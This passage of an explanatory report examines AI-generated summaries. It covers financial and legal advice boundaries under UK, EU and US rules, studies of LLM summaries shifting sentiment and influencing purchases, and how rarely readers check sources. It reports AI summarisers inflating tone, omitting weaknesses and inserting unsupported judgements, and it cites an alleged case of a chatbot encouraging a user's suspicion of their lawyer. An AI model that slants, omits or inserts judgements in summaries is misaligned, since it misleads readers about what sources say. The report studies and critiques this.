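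Two of the FCA's worked examples bear on how a summary should treat other people's opinions. In the first, a website shows an unconnected company's widely used star rating of whether funds are good value. If the website doesn't endorse the rating, it is probably only giving information. In the second, the website works out its own rating. That is likely to be regulated advice if the firm lacks the relevant authorisation, because calling a fund "good value" is implicit advice on the merits of buying it.

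The same distinction applies to the imaginary analyst Anna Berg. "Berg thinks the shares are cheap" resembles the first website, and "The shares are cheap" resembles the second. So a summariser who drops the attribution, as Ding and colleagues' rules allow, could turn information into advice.

Whether an opinion counts as regulated advice also depends on who gives it. According to the FCA's *PERG 8.24 Advising on investments*, a firm with authorisation for most other regulated activities does not need permission to advise unless it makes personal recommendations, which are aimed at a particular person. Everyone else faces the wider test, which also covers impersonal advice. A bank could send all its customers its opinions of specific funds without giving regulated advice, but an unauthorised company that did the same would probably be giving it.

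EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026) reports that the FCA places general-purpose chatbots outside its remit, and tools built specifically to give financial advice probably inside it, although an AI company without authorisation might be expected to face the wider test. Fatchett (2026), in *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?*, argues that this position deserves serious scrutiny. The guidance partly supports each side. Under it, whether a communication counts as advice depends mainly on content and context, and a chatbot's answer to "Should I buy this fund?" looks like advice on both counts. But when a customer asks a purely factual question, it also matters whether the speaker runs an advisory business.

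The FCA may yet clarify this. Its Mills Review of AI in retail finance, published in July 2026, recommended that the FCA test how the boundary applies to conversations with general-purpose models, according to Skadden's *FCA’s Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* (2026). The review left open whether the FCA should then amend its guidance, ask the government for a change or change nothing. Professional Adviser's *FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI* (2026) reports that an FCA official said in October that the regulator would not advocate new legislation on AI. EconoTimes reports that only 40% of the 5,026 people in an FCA-commissioned survey recognised that someone who received investment advice from a general-purpose AI tool would have no formal route to recourse.

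### Personal recommendations in the EU

The EU's main law on investment services, known as MiFID II, covers only personal recommendations. ESMA's *Supervisory briefing on understanding the definition of advice under MiFID II* (2023) breaks the definition into five tests, all of which a communication must meet. (ESMA is the EU's financial markets regulator, and the briefing is not binding.)

1. It is a recommendation.
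2. It concerns one or more transactions in financial instruments, such as buying, holding or selling units in a fund.
3. It is presented as suitable for the person, or based on their circumstances.
4. It is not issued exclusively to the public.
5. The person receives it as an investor or potential investor, or as an agent for one.

The first test covers implicit recommendations, even unintended ones. A firm can make one by placing special emphasis on one product's advantages, or by saying that "people like you tend to buy this product". The briefing also applies to free advice and to automated systems that deal with clients.

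The third test is a version of fit, but it depends on whether the product appears to suit the client. A product that is wrong for the client can still be "presented as suitable", and a reasonable observer's impression counts for more than the firm's reasoning. If clients have described their finances and could reasonably expect the firm to use that information, ESMA treats any recommendation as based on it, even if the firm ignored the information or added a disclaimer. But someone who gave a firm their details for a mortgage cannot reasonably expect its online share-dealing service to use them.

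By the same reasoning, a user who told a chatbot their age and savings earlier in a conversation would expect a later summary to take them into account. It is less clear what the user should expect if they mentioned these details months ago in a separate chat and the chatbot has a memory feature.

The UK uses a similar idea of a personal recommendation for its authorised firms, and one of the FCA's examples shows that it can depend on whom the firm addresses. In the example, a firm replaces one fund with another on its "Best Buy" list. It makes a personal recommendation if it writes to the customers who hold the old fund to tell them about the change, but not if it publishes the change in a newsletter, even if some of those customers read it.

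The EU test is narrower overall but stricter about comparisons of specific investments. The FCA's examples of information include a comparison of the benefits and risks of one investment with another. ESMA's equivalent example covers only types of investment, because comparing specific products could amount to a recommendation. The two regulators therefore differ on the kind of text a user requests when asking a chatbot to summarise two fund reports side by side.

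### What targeted support changed

On 6 April 2026 the UK introduced targeted support, a service between general guidance and full advice. It lets authorised firms make recommendations designed for groups of similar people. Under the FCA's *Advice Guidance Boundary Review (Targeted Support) Instrument 2026* (2026), the firm uses information about someone to place them in a group, and recommends something as suitable because they belong to it. The firm must state that it has not considered the person's circumstances comprehensively, that the recommendation isn't specific to them, and which characteristics define the group. Staff who provide the service need no formal qualifications.

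The UK's targeted support reform did not change the line between information and advice. The government's *Targeted Support Consultation Response* (2025) accepted that a targeted support recommendation would be a personal recommendation under the existing definition. Amending that definition would have disrupted existing advice services, so the government created a separate regulated activity with its own standards, which firms need permission to carry on.

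In the UK, a sentence such as "People in their fifties with small pensions often choose this fund" is therefore still a recommendation if a firm presents it as a reason to buy. The reform gives authorised firms a cheaper way to make such recommendations lawfully. A company whose chatbot adds such a sentence to a summary benefits from the reform only if it gets permission and supplies the required statement.

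### Legal information and legal advice

US states restrict the practice of law to licensed lawyers, though they define it differently. In a leading case, *New York County Lawyers' Association v. Dacey* (1967), New York's highest court decided that publishing the bestselling book *How to Avoid Probate!* was not practising law. Norman Dacey, who was not a lawyer, wrote the book, which contained forms and instructions for passing on property through trusts. The court adopted the opinion of a dissenting judge in the lower court, who had reasoned that the book offered general advice to the public and that Dacey had no personal relationship with any particular reader.

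A book can therefore be full of instructions and still be legal information. On this view, information becomes legal advice when it is fitted to a particular person's situation. In *Florida Bar v. Brumbaugh* (1978), Florida's supreme court let a secretarial service sell divorce forms and type up what customers had written on them, but not tell customers which forms they needed. As with the friend and the restaurants, the sensitive step was picking one of several items for a particular person.

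Software is hard to classify because it resembles both a book and a secretary. In 1999 a federal judge in Texas held that *Quicken Family Lawyer*, a program that asked users questions and adapted documents to their answers, amounted to unauthorised practice of law. The state legislature responded by exempting software clearly labelled as no substitute for a lawyer's advice, and an appeals court set the ruling aside. A disclaimer can therefore exempt software in Texas, an effect that ESMA does not give disclaimers.

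In March 2026 Nippon Life Insurance Company of America sued OpenAI in a federal court in Illinois, alleging among other things that ChatGPT had practised law without a licence. According to the complaint, someone who had settled a disability claim gave ChatGPT a message from their lawyer and asked whether the lawyer was gaslighting them. It alleges that the answer encouraged this suspicion and that ChatGPT later helped draft filings to try to reopen the case. Although these are only allegations, they show how a request to interpret one document can lead to an evaluation of it and then to action. The exchange was also about one person's dispute, so it is hard to compare with Dacey's book.

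### Six summaries of a fund report

We can now return to the six summaries of the knee trial and move them to finance. Suppose that an invented fund, the Larkfield Fund, publishes this report:

> The fund holds shares in 240 small companies and returned 0.6 percentage points more than its index over 12 months. Trading in the shares of 31 of these companies was suspended, and the fund valued those shares at their last price. The managers want a longer record before judging their strategy.

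The suspended shares correspond to the dropouts. If the shares are now worth less than their last price, the result looks better than it was.

The table applies the FCA's wider test to someone who asked only for a summary, and the EU test to the user who retires in two years and is thinking of moving their savings into the fund. The verdicts are interpretations of the guidance, and a regulator might disagree with several.

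| Kind | Summary | Advice under the FCA's wider test? | Personal recommendation under the EU test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restatement | All the facts above, in fewer words | No | No |
| Supplied inference | Larkfield beat its index by 0.6 points, but trading in 31 of its shares was suspended because the companies were failing. | Unclear | Unclear |
| Overgeneralisation | Larkfield beats its index. | Possibly | Possibly |
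| Omission | Over 12 months Larkfield, which holds 240 small companies, returned 0.6 points more than its index. The managers want a longer record. | Possibly | Unlikely |
| Framing | Larkfield did only marginally better than its index over 12 months. | Probably | Possibly |
| Recommendation | Investors should consider Larkfield. | Probably | Probably |

Whether the recommendation counts as advice under EU law depends entirely on what the user has said. Without the remark about retirement, "Investors should consider Larkfield" would probably fail the third test, because nothing presents the fund as suitable for this reader. It would still be advice in the ordinary sense and probably under the FCA's wider test. If the subject were wills instead of funds, a New York court that followed *Dacey* would presumably reach the same conclusion as under the EU test.

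The supplied inference is hard to classify for a different reason. "Because the companies were failing" is phrased as a fact, and both regulators distinguish facts from opinions. Neither regulator's test for advice depends on whether the fact came from the source, so a summariser could invent a reason that frightens the reader away from the fund and arguably not be giving advice. EU law addresses this separately by requiring investment firms to make their information fair, clear and not misleading even when they aren't advising.

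For framing, the FCA's test depends on whether "only marginally" is a *significant* element of evaluation. It probably is for a reader deciding whether to buy, and it counts against buying. The EU test is stricter because the phrase has to suggest a course of action. It might well do so for the user who is about to retire, and more clearly if that user had asked for a comparison with a second fund and the summary had described the second fund without "only".

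Parts of the FCA's guidance conflict when applied to this omission. Leaving out the suspensions could make the summary "selected, rather than balanced", and they would probably matter to a buyer. But every summary is selective, and a summariser who drops the suspensions to save space may have made no judgement about the fund's merits. The impartial observer must also ask whether the customer could reasonably have understood the words as advice. A reader who doesn't know anything is missing sees two dry sentences about performance and has no reason to read them as advice. The case for calling the omission advice is therefore weaker when it is well hidden, even though a hidden omission may influence the decision more than an obvious one.

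One way to reconcile the two parts is to let the observer see the source. If the user pasted the report into the chat, it is arguably part of "what passed between the parties", and the observer can then notice the 31 suspended shares. This shows that the summary is unbalanced, but it doesn't change what the user, who may not have read the report, could have understood.

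## How summaries change readers' decisions

A summary of the Larkfield Fund that leaves out the suspended shares might persuade someone to buy without counting as advice. Several researchers have tested how summaries affect readers' choices, or have studied the summaries on shopping and travel sites, but their results often do not separate three effects.

Suppose an experimenter gives some shoppers a lukewarm review of a headlamp, others an equally lukewarm summary of it, and the rest an enthusiastic summary. If the first two groups choose differently, the cause is reading a summary instead of the full review, perhaps because people find a short text easier to act on. The effect of slant is the difference between the choices of the two groups that read summaries.

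A summary that departs from its source may also lead people to a choice that the source would not have led them to. The departure doesn't make the summary more persuasive, since shoppers who see only the enthusiastic summary will respond the same way whether the review was lukewarm or glowing. Sparck Jones's test with the librarians was meant to catch such changes in people's choices, but an enthusiastic summary of a glowing review is slanted and could still pass it.

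### How often models change the tone of a text

*Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa, Somane and colleagues, 2025), a study from the University of California San Diego, examined both summaries and their readers. Six models summarised 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics and 1,000 interviews from the US broadcasters NPR and CNN. GPT-4o-mini, acting as an LLM judge, labelled every source and every summary positive, neutral or negative. The framing-change fraction, φ, is the share of summaries whose label differs from their source's:

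φ = (1/n) Σ I(source label ≠ summary label)

Here n is the number of summaries, and I is 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 when it doesn't.

A separate primacy score, ψ, measures how often a summary favours the start of its source. The researchers split each source into three equal parts, converted the parts and the summary into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and scored how similar the summary was to each part. If b is its similarity to the beginning and m its similarity to the middle, then

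ψ = (1/n) Σ I(b > m + 0.05)

On average, the models changed the sentiment in 26.42% of summaries and favoured the beginning of the source text in 10.12%. An earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), reported 21.86% and 5.94%. The averages rose because the researchers added two newer models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-27B, which changed the sentiment in 42–46% of interview summaries and 27–28% of review summaries. The results for the original four models stayed the same.

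The university's press release, *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, rounds the main figure to 26.5% and applies it to reviews. That figure is an average across reviews and interviews, and the figure for reviews alone is about 22%. The release also mentions a 60% hallucination rate, which Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* attributes to questions about products. The 60% rate comes from a separate task in which models judged whether news from after their training was true, so it is not evidence about summaries.

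A changed label does not always mean that a summary misrepresents its source. In one example, a reviewer likes a Samsung tablet's apps and price, complains about its storage and battery, and decides to return it. The judge labelled this review neutral and GPT-3.5-turbo's summary negative. But the summary includes the good and bad points and the decision to return the tablet, which is probably what a shopper most needs to know.

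The judge also makes mistakes. When Alessa and colleagues had it predict the star ratings of 500 reviews, it chose the right category (positive, neutral or negative) 92% of the time. If it independently mislabelled 8% of reviews and 8% of summaries, it would give a review and its summary different labels about 15% of the time (1 − 0.92²), even if no summary changed the tone. Three of the models had framing-change fractions of 14.5–16% on reviews. The judge probably makes the same mistake on a mixed review and its summary, so false alarms should be rarer than this calculation suggests, but they could still account for a good part of those figures.

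The primacy score depends on a debatable idea of balance. Alessa and colleagues told the paper's peer reviewers that all parts of an interview are equally valid. The area chair, who oversaw the reviews, objected that summarising would then be pointless. One reviewer complained that the study had no human summaries for comparison. The researchers replied that companies use these models on more text than people could feasibly summarise, so what matters is whether the models' biases are acceptable. That is a reasonable answer for a shopping site with millions of reviews, but without the human comparison we don't know how much of the change comes with any attempt to shorten a text.

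### Fifteen remedies with opposite effects

Alessa and colleagues tried 18 ways of reducing these problems. Three dealt with the news questions and 15 with summaries. Some changed the prompt, some divided or reordered the source, and others altered how the model chose its words.

In the earlier version of the paper, all 15 methods reduced the share of review summaries that changed the original's framing when used with Phi-3-mini, but increased it with Llama-3.2-3B, another small model. For example, a prompt to avoid framing bias and preserve the original sentiment lowered the share from 34.5% to 25.5% for Phi-3-mini but raised it from 14.9% to 24.0% for Llama-3.2-3B. Belem and colleagues had more success telling newer models to preserve a claim's certainty, so instructions may work better on more capable models or for narrower goals.

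For the larger Llama-3-8B, the best method reduced the fraction from 14.5% to 13.6%, or nine fewer reviews in 1,000. It worked by making the model less likely to choose negative words, which seems unhelpful to someone who wants to know what is wrong with a product. It also raised the primacy score from 7.0% to 18.4%.

### A test with 70 readers

For the reader test, the researchers picked neutral or negative reviews whose summaries were positive. Seventy people read either the original reviews or the summaries, which covered products such as headsets, headlamps and radios. According to Live Science, they said they would buy the product 83.7% of the time after reading a summary and 52.3% after reading a review. They were also willing to pay 4.5% more after reading a summary.

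The paper's abstract and the press release both say people were 32% more likely to buy. The gap is 32 percentage points with the rounded figures of 84% and 52%, or 31 with the exact ones. In relative terms, people were 60% more likely to choose the product.

The result seems to conflict with the rest of the study, in which models usually toned down praise. This table shows how sentiment changed, as a percentage of each original model's review summaries.

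| Model | Any change | More positive than the review | More negative than the review | Neutral or negative review became positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 16.0 | 7.9 | 8.1 | 4.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 14.9 | 7.6 | 7.3 | 3.9 |
| Llama-3-8B | 14.5 | 6.5 | 8.0 | 3.7 |
| Phi-3-mini | 34.5 | 10.7 | 23.8 | 3.8 |

The most common change was from positive to neutral, which happened in 6–7% of summaries for three of the models and 21% for Phi-3-mini. The reader test used only the kind of change in the last column, which happened in about 4% of summaries, and the press release says that the researchers chose extreme cases. The test therefore shows how much a summary can influence shoppers when it turns a negative review into a positive one, which these models did not do often.

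As a rough estimate, if 4% of summaries raise the chance of a purchase by 31 percentage points and the rest change nothing, summaries raise it by just over one point on average. The more frequent changes from positive to neutral could cancel out that increase. But the average understates the risk for shoppers looking at a bad product, because only neutral and negative reviews can become positive. If a quarter of the reviews were neutral or negative, the 4% of summaries that make a review positive would be 16% of the summaries of those reviews.

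ScienceBlog's *Chatbots Are Rewriting What You Think About the Products You Buy* reports that participants chose between two manufacturers of each product. If so, the 52% baseline is close to chance, and 84% reflects a preference for one headlamp over another. Changing which headlamp people prefer is presumably easier than persuading them to buy one at all.

The researchers' statistical test appears to treat all the answers as independent, although each person judged several products, so the result is less certain than the reported p < 0.001 implies. Even so, a gap of 31 points is unlikely to be chance. Its cause is less clear, because the experiment compared full reviews with slanted summaries and had no group that read a faithful summary of the same reviews. Some of the effect could come from the summaries being shorter, and the experiment can't show how much.

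### Search pages with a chosen slant

Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) come closer to isolating the effect of slant in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*. They showed 2,004 people mock search results on four publicly debated health topics. Some pages had no AI summary. The others had one at the top or in the middle that emphasised either benefits or harms. Participants then reported their attitude to the topic, how likely they were to act on it, and their support for related policies.

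The table compares each kind of summary with the pages without a summary. The effects are in standard deviations (Cohen's d), and a negative number means people became less favourable.

| Outcome | Summary emphasising benefits | Summary emphasising harms |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude | 0.25 | −0.27 |
| Intention to act | 0.09 (not significant) | −0.21 |
| Support for policies | 0.04 (not significant) | −0.23 |

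An effect of 0.25 is modest. If attitudes follow a bell curve, the average person who read about benefits was more favourable than about 60% of those who saw no summary.

Xu and colleagues report that summaries influenced all three outcomes, but they base this on a joint test of the two kinds of summary. On their own, the summaries about benefits had no clear effect on what people intended to do or which policies they supported. The difference in strength between the two kinds was not significant either, so the study does not show that warnings are more persuasive than praise.

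This design separates the effect of slant from the effect of having any summary. People who read about benefits and people who read about harms both had a summary, so only slant can explain the gap of about half a standard deviation between their attitudes. The two effects on attitudes are also almost equal and opposite, so there is no sign that having a summary pushed people in one direction regardless of what it emphasised.

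Summaries at the top of the page influenced attitudes more than those in the middle, although the difference was small and clear only for summaries about harms. Position had no significant effect on intentions or policy support. Summaries about benefits had more influence on people who knew less about the topic, and people with more trust in AI were generally easier to persuade. People who rely on a summary because they don't know much about a subject may therefore be the ones it influences most.

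Xu and colleagues' experiment shows that a slanted summary can change what people think. It can't show how often real search engines produce one, because the researchers chose the slant themselves. The participants also hadn't gone looking for the information, and they reported what they intended to do rather than doing it.

### Summaries on travel and shopping sites

Studies of summaries already in use can help show how often slant occurs. In *Soft Deception by Design*, Quan and Shen (2026) compared TripAdvisor's AI summaries of 905 hotels with 96,630 guest reviews of those hotels. They measured sentiment with VADER, a program that scores text from −1 to +1 based on its emotional words. The summaries averaged 0.94 and the reviews 0.71. The gap was about 0.2 for good hotels but 0.4 or more for poor ones, and it was also larger for hotels with few reviews. As a result, the hotels' summaries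 resembled one another more than their reviews did.

Some of this gap may come from comparing a single text with an average. Suppose that nine guests out of ten write reviews that score 0.9 and the tenth writes one that scores −0.9. The reviews average 0.72, but a summary in the tone of the nine satisfied guests would score 0.9, which is 0.18 higher, without exaggerating anyone's praise. It might also leave out the tenth guest's complaint, which could matter a great deal to someone choosing a hotel if the complaint was about bedbugs. A VADER score doesn't show whether a summary omitted a complaint or mentioned it politely.

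Quan and Shen suggest that models tend towards positive language because of how companies train them, and that this tendency appears when the models have few reviews to work with. Their data fit this explanation but do not test it. The models in the San Diego study, which summarised one review at a time, showed no such tendency. The two results are compatible because a travel site's summaries combine many reviews and may follow instructions from a company that wants people to book rooms.

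Zhai and Ching (2026), in *AI Summary Overrepresents Fake Reviews*, propose a more specific mechanism for Amazon. Its system finds the keywords that reviews mention most often and works out how people feel about each one, using only the reviews that mention it. A small language model then turns the results into a paragraph. Zhai and Ching found that fake reviews are longer, more positive and more similar to each other than genuine ones, presumably because people paid to praise a product list its obvious merits. Fake reviews are therefore more likely to contain the common keywords.

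Fake reviews carry more weight in a keyword's sentiment than in the star rating if they mention the keyword more often than genuine reviews do. In an invented example, 20 of a product's 100 reviews are fake, and 18 of the fake reviews and 32 of the genuine ones mention a keyword. Fake reviews then make up 36% of the reviews that determine the keyword's sentiment, but only 20% of those behind the star rating.

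Zhai and Ching could not identify every fake review, so they compared products that were more and less likely to have them. They assumed, for example, that products sold by Amazon itself were less likely to have fake reviews. The products more likely to have them had summaries that were more positive than their star ratings would predict. This pattern disappeared among expensive products, for which buying fake reviews costs more, as one would expect if fake reviews were the cause.

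They also found that after Amazon introduced the summaries in 2023, the sales ranks of products it sold itself fell by around 10% relative to other products, while those of products more likely to have fake reviews rose by around 20%. This is some of the little evidence connecting slant in real summaries with real purchases, but other changes on Amazon during the same period could have contributed to these shifts.

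Merely having a summary may affect sales too. Zhai and Ching cite Wang, Tong and Dong, who found that introducing AI summaries increased purchase rates and led people to look at more listings instead of reading more reviews. We can't attribute the increase to convenience alone without knowing how positive those summaries were.

### A field experiment with car buyers

*When AI Disclosure Backfires*, by Choi, Ghose and colleagues, is the best attempt to separate these effects using real purchases. Between November 2024 and August 2025, the researchers randomly assigned 152,634 shoppers on a car-selling platform in Asia to seven versions of its product pages. One version had no summary of the reviews. The other six had either a balanced summary, covering strengths and weaknesses, or a positive-only one. Each type appeared with no label, with a label crediting a human editor, or with a label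 saying that AI had generated it.

Each group had between 21,000 and 23,000 people. The appointment rate in the table is the share of viewed cars for which people asked to see a dealer.

| Summary | Label | Appointment rate | Cars bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 2.49% | 60 |
| Balanced | None | 2.51% | 70 |
| Balanced | Human editor | 2.41% | 97 |
| Balanced | AI | 2.97% | 38 |
| Positive only | None | 2.70% | 85 |
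| Positive only | Human editor | 2.70% | 110 |
| Positive only | AI | 2.47% | 87 |

Adding a balanced summary without a label made almost no difference to appointments, and the difference between 60 and 70 purchases could easily be due to chance. There is little sign that a summary alone increased car sales on this platform.

Without a label, leaving out the weaknesses raised the appointment rate from 2.51% to 2.70%, a statistically significant increase. Purchases rose from 70 to 85, which was not statistically significant. These effects are far smaller than the one in the San Diego test. The cars cost about $62,000 on average, and buyers could talk to a dealer before deciding, so they had a reason and an opportunity to look beyond the summary.

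The AI label had a much larger effect. On balanced summaries, it increased appointments but reduced purchases from 70 to 38. Choi and colleagues suggest that shoppers believed the AI had processed many reviews, so they took both the strengths and the weaknesses more seriously. In their explanation, the strengths drew shoppers to the dealer, but the weaknesses then discouraged them from buying. The label made almost no difference to purchases on positive-only summaries, which fits this explanation because those summaries listed no weaknesses.

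Choi and colleagues warn that laws requiring AI labels could backfire by reducing platforms' sales. For shoppers, a lost sale isn't necessarily bad, since someone who decides against an expensive car after taking its faults seriously may have chosen well. The more worrying implication is that these laws could give platforms a reason to leave out weaknesses. Among summaries with an AI label, the positive-only version sold 87 cars and the balanced one 38, so a platform could more than double its sales by removing the weaknesses. Choi and colleagues cite CarMax and Newegg as companies that already use positive-only summaries. Companies choose this kind of slant, so it would remain even if the model followed its instructions perfectly.

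### When a slanted summary is deceptive

Quan and Shen argue that inflated summaries may be deceptive under US law. Since 1983 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers, has treated a company's claim, omission or practice as deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning likely to affect their decisions about a product. The FTC does not have to show that the company intended to deceive anyone.

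This standard fits hidden omissions, such as Larkfield's suspended shares, better than the tests for financial advice do. Even if nobody takes the summary as advice, it is enough that a reasonable person would come away with a false impression that mattered to their choice. In its 1983 statement, the FTC warns that accurate text may not correct a misleading headline, because reasonable people may read only the headline. Many will presumably treat a summary the same way, so a travel site may not be able to defend a misleading summary by pointing to the full reviews below it.

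Each existing study provides part of the evidence. Quan and Shen measured the tone of real summaries but did not ask readers what they believed, so a gap of 0.23 in a sentiment score doesn't show that anyone was misled. In a better test, researchers would ask people who had read a hotel's summary to estimate how many guests had complained about the hotel, then compare their answers with the reviews. The San Diego test is evidence that a change of tone can affect decisions, at least when the change is extreme, but it used summaries the researchers had selected, not ones from a shopping site. In the car experiment, omitting the weaknesses affected real purchases mainly when the summary had an AI label.

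The deception standard concerns what consumers come to believe about a product, so a summary that accurately reflects its reviews can still mislead people if those reviews are fake. Zhai and Ching warn that making Amazon's system more accurate would only increase the bias, because the system would get better at finding the themes that fake reviews share. A separate FTC rule, in effect since October 2024, targets fake reviews directly. Removing fake reviews before the system summarises the rest would help shoppers more than making the summary match its source more closely.

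## Whether readers can detect inserted judgements, and how to measure it

Inserted judgements would do less harm if readers noticed them. But readers who have only the summary often can't detect them, however carefully they read, because the evidence they need is in the source.

### Two sources, one summary

Two reports of the knee trial could be identical except that the first recommends only a longer trial and the second also recommends supervised exercise. A summariser could write "People with knee pain should consider supervised exercise" for either one. That sentence would be faithful to the second report but an inserted judgement in a summary of the first. A reader who sees only the sentence has the same evidence in both cases, so any method of judging it must give the same verdict on both and be wrong about one.

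Experts and LLM judges also need the source to tell whether the summariser inserted a judgement. A doctor may notice that a medical claim is false, but the summariser may have copied the mistake from the source.

A reader can still estimate the odds. Let I mean that the summariser inserted the recommendation, and let T be the text of the summary. By Bayes' theorem,

odds(I | T) = odds(I) × P(T | I) / P(T | not I)

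If a recommendation's wording is equally likely whether the summariser inserted it or took it from the source, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the reader cannot tell from the wording which happened. A reader who knows that the summariser inserted 20% of its recommendations should give each one a 20% chance of being an insertion. A phrase such as "in my view" would change that estimate, but a smooth paraphrase would not.

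*AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026) describes a test with real pairs of sources. The researchers added an unsupported diagnosis to some patient records, made matching records with only the wording changed, and had a model summarise both. A clinician then compared 24 pairs of summaries without knowing which record each came from. In one pair, the clinician judged that both summaries mentioned the condition, so its presence couldn't reveal which record the model had read.

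The same problem arises in Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above many search results. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) collected overviews of trending US searches in March and April 2026 and used a language model to check 98,020 claims against the cited pages. The model found that 7.0% of the claims appeared in none of the cited pages, 2.7% contradicted one of them, and 1.4% concerned points on which the pages disagreed. One overview said that Artemis II orbits the Moon, although a cited page explained that the mission would loop around it without entering orbit. The paper notes that someone who reads only the overview cannot detect such a conflict.

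These three figures add up to 11%, which is probably an overestimate. The researchers did not collect pages from social media and video sites. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5%. Some weather figures had also changed by the time the researchers saved the cited pages.

### How often people open the source

Readers can use links to sources to detect inserted judgements, but only if they click on them. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) analysed browsing data that 900 US adults shared for March 2025. On search pages with an AI summary, they clicked on a source cited in the summary in 1% of visits and on an ordinary search result in 8%. On pages without a summary, they clicked on an ordinary result in 15% of visits.

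People may ask different questions when a summary appears. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) adjusted for the length and form of each search and for differences between people, and the gap remained. They note that observational data can't show that the summaries caused it. They could match clicks only to the first three sources in each summary, so they may have missed some, and the data are now more than a year and a half old. Even if everyone who clicked on a cited source had caught every insertion, readers would have caught insertions this way in only about 1% of visits.

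Low click rates are not always a sign of carelessness, since many searches don't need checking, but people seldom open sources even when their task is to judge accuracy. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. ChatGPT's references got the most attention, with a hover rate of about 22% and a click rate of about 12%. The students still gave most of the systems more than 4 out of 5 for satisfaction. Displaying citations better may not be enough to get people to open them. *Seeing to Think?* (2026) compared several ways of showing citations, including a sidebar, a footer and previews that appear on hovering. The design affected how people explored the citations, but in every version they clicked through to a full text less than once per round.

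People who check a chatbot's answers often use sources other than the links it supplies. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six factual questions and a chatbot that was wrong about half the time. Participants earned a small bonus for correct answers and could search the web, while a browser extension recorded the pages they visited. Excluding other AI tools, only 1% of the pages they opened came from links the chatbot had supplied. Some people always checked and others never did, and the decision depended more on the person than on the answer.

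Checking other sources can show that a claim is false, but not whether the summarised paper made it. A patient who looks up knee exercises will find that NICE recommends them, and may conclude that the summary of the trial was accurate even if the paper made no recommendation.

All four studies concern answers with links. Someone who pastes a contract into a chatbot already has the source, though they presumably asked for a summary to avoid reading it. None of these studies shows how often such people look back at the document.

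### Citations and links to phrases

A citation is a weak clue that an answer is accurate. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) tested six models that were told to cite their sources when answering questions about the news. The models did so in 85–98% of their answers, but those that cited sources more often were not consistently more accurate.

Citations may help more when they lead directly to the evidence for a claim. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) tested a chatbot that answered questions about website data, such as what share of visitors had put something in their cart. Each claim had a link to the analysis behind it. When the chatbot was always right, people tended to rate claims with links as more accurate than claims without an explanation. When it sometimes made mistakes, they appeared to rate incorrect claims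 with links as less accurate. So the links seem to have done more than make every claim look trustworthy.

*Traceable Text* (Kambhamettu, Flores and Head, 2024) provides the most direct evidence on summaries. Twenty people answered questions about patients' medical notes, with each note shown on screen beside a GPT-4 summary. Some of the summaries contained real errors. In one case, the note described a patient's high blood pressure as stable, but the summary said that the doctor had requested extra tests to monitor it. For half of the questions, readers could point at a phrase in the summary to see the matching passage highlighted in the note.

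On the summaries with errors, readers answered 12.5% of the questions correctly without the links (5 of 40) and 70% with them (28 of 40). The links also cut the average time per question from 2.9 minutes to 1.8. Readers without the links were usually wrong, but confidence in the answers did not differ significantly with or without them.

The 12.5% may understate how often readers detected the errors. Kambhamettu and colleagues designed the questions to be tricky, and a correct answer meant choosing all the right options out of five, so a reader could have noticed the error and still missed an option. However, readers without the links answered 75% of similar questions correctly on summaries that experts had verified, so the format alone is unlikely to explain the low score. Readers can evidently have the source in view without comparing it with the summary.

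A language model also created the links, and experts found 129 of the 159 they checked completely correct. A wrong link could make an insertion look well supported. Links also can't show a premise that the summary leaves out. If "only a marginal benefit" linked to the 0.6 points in the trial report, readers could judge the number themselves, but they still wouldn't know what the summariser had counted as marginal.

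Omissions are even harder to detect, because the summary has no phrase to link to the source. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts clinical notes, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%, but that omissions may be especially hard to spot. The *Traceable Text* tool partly addresses this by letting readers hold down a key to highlight every source passage the summary covers. In the knee trial, the sentence about the 31 dropouts would not be highlighted.

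### A rule for marking judgements

Readers would have less to detect if summarisers labelled their own additions. US intelligence analysts already have to do this under ICD 203, a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the intelligence agencies. The directive sets out formal standards for analysis, which the agencies adopted as a result of a law Congress passed after a faulty 2002 assessment of Iraq's weapons programmes.

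The current version, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), tells analysts to distinguish clearly between three things:

- underlying information, meaning the intelligence that the analysis uses
- assumptions, which are "suppositions used to frame or support an argument"
- judgements, which are conclusions based on the information, the analysis and the assumptions

Under the directive, analysts should state an assumption when an argument depends on it or when it fills an important gap, and explain what would follow if it proved wrong. The directive also assigns percentage ranges to words for probability, such as 55–80% for "likely". It also requires analysts to acknowledge significant contrary information, which should discourage some misleading omissions.

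McMahon (2024), in *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI*, explains what the rule would require of a generative AI tool. Suppose a surveillance team reports that a suspect drove through red lights, went the wrong way down a one-way street and stopped at the roadside. A tool that summarises this as driving "evasively" has replaced the facts with an interpretation. McMahon would have the tool list what the team saw, say that such behaviour may indicate an attempt to avoid surveillance, and cite a source for that view.

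The recommendation from the knee trial could follow the same pattern:

> **Reported:** The supervised exercise group scored 0.6 points lower on a 10-point pain scale than the leaflet group. Thirty-one of 240 people dropped out, mostly from the exercise group.
> **Assumption:** A small improvement is worth 12 weeks of classes.
> **Judgement:** People with knee pain should consider supervised exercise.

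With this format, the two reports would no longer produce the same summary, because a recommendation made by the trial's authors would appear under "Reported". The format also shows the value premise, which a reader with small children may reject.

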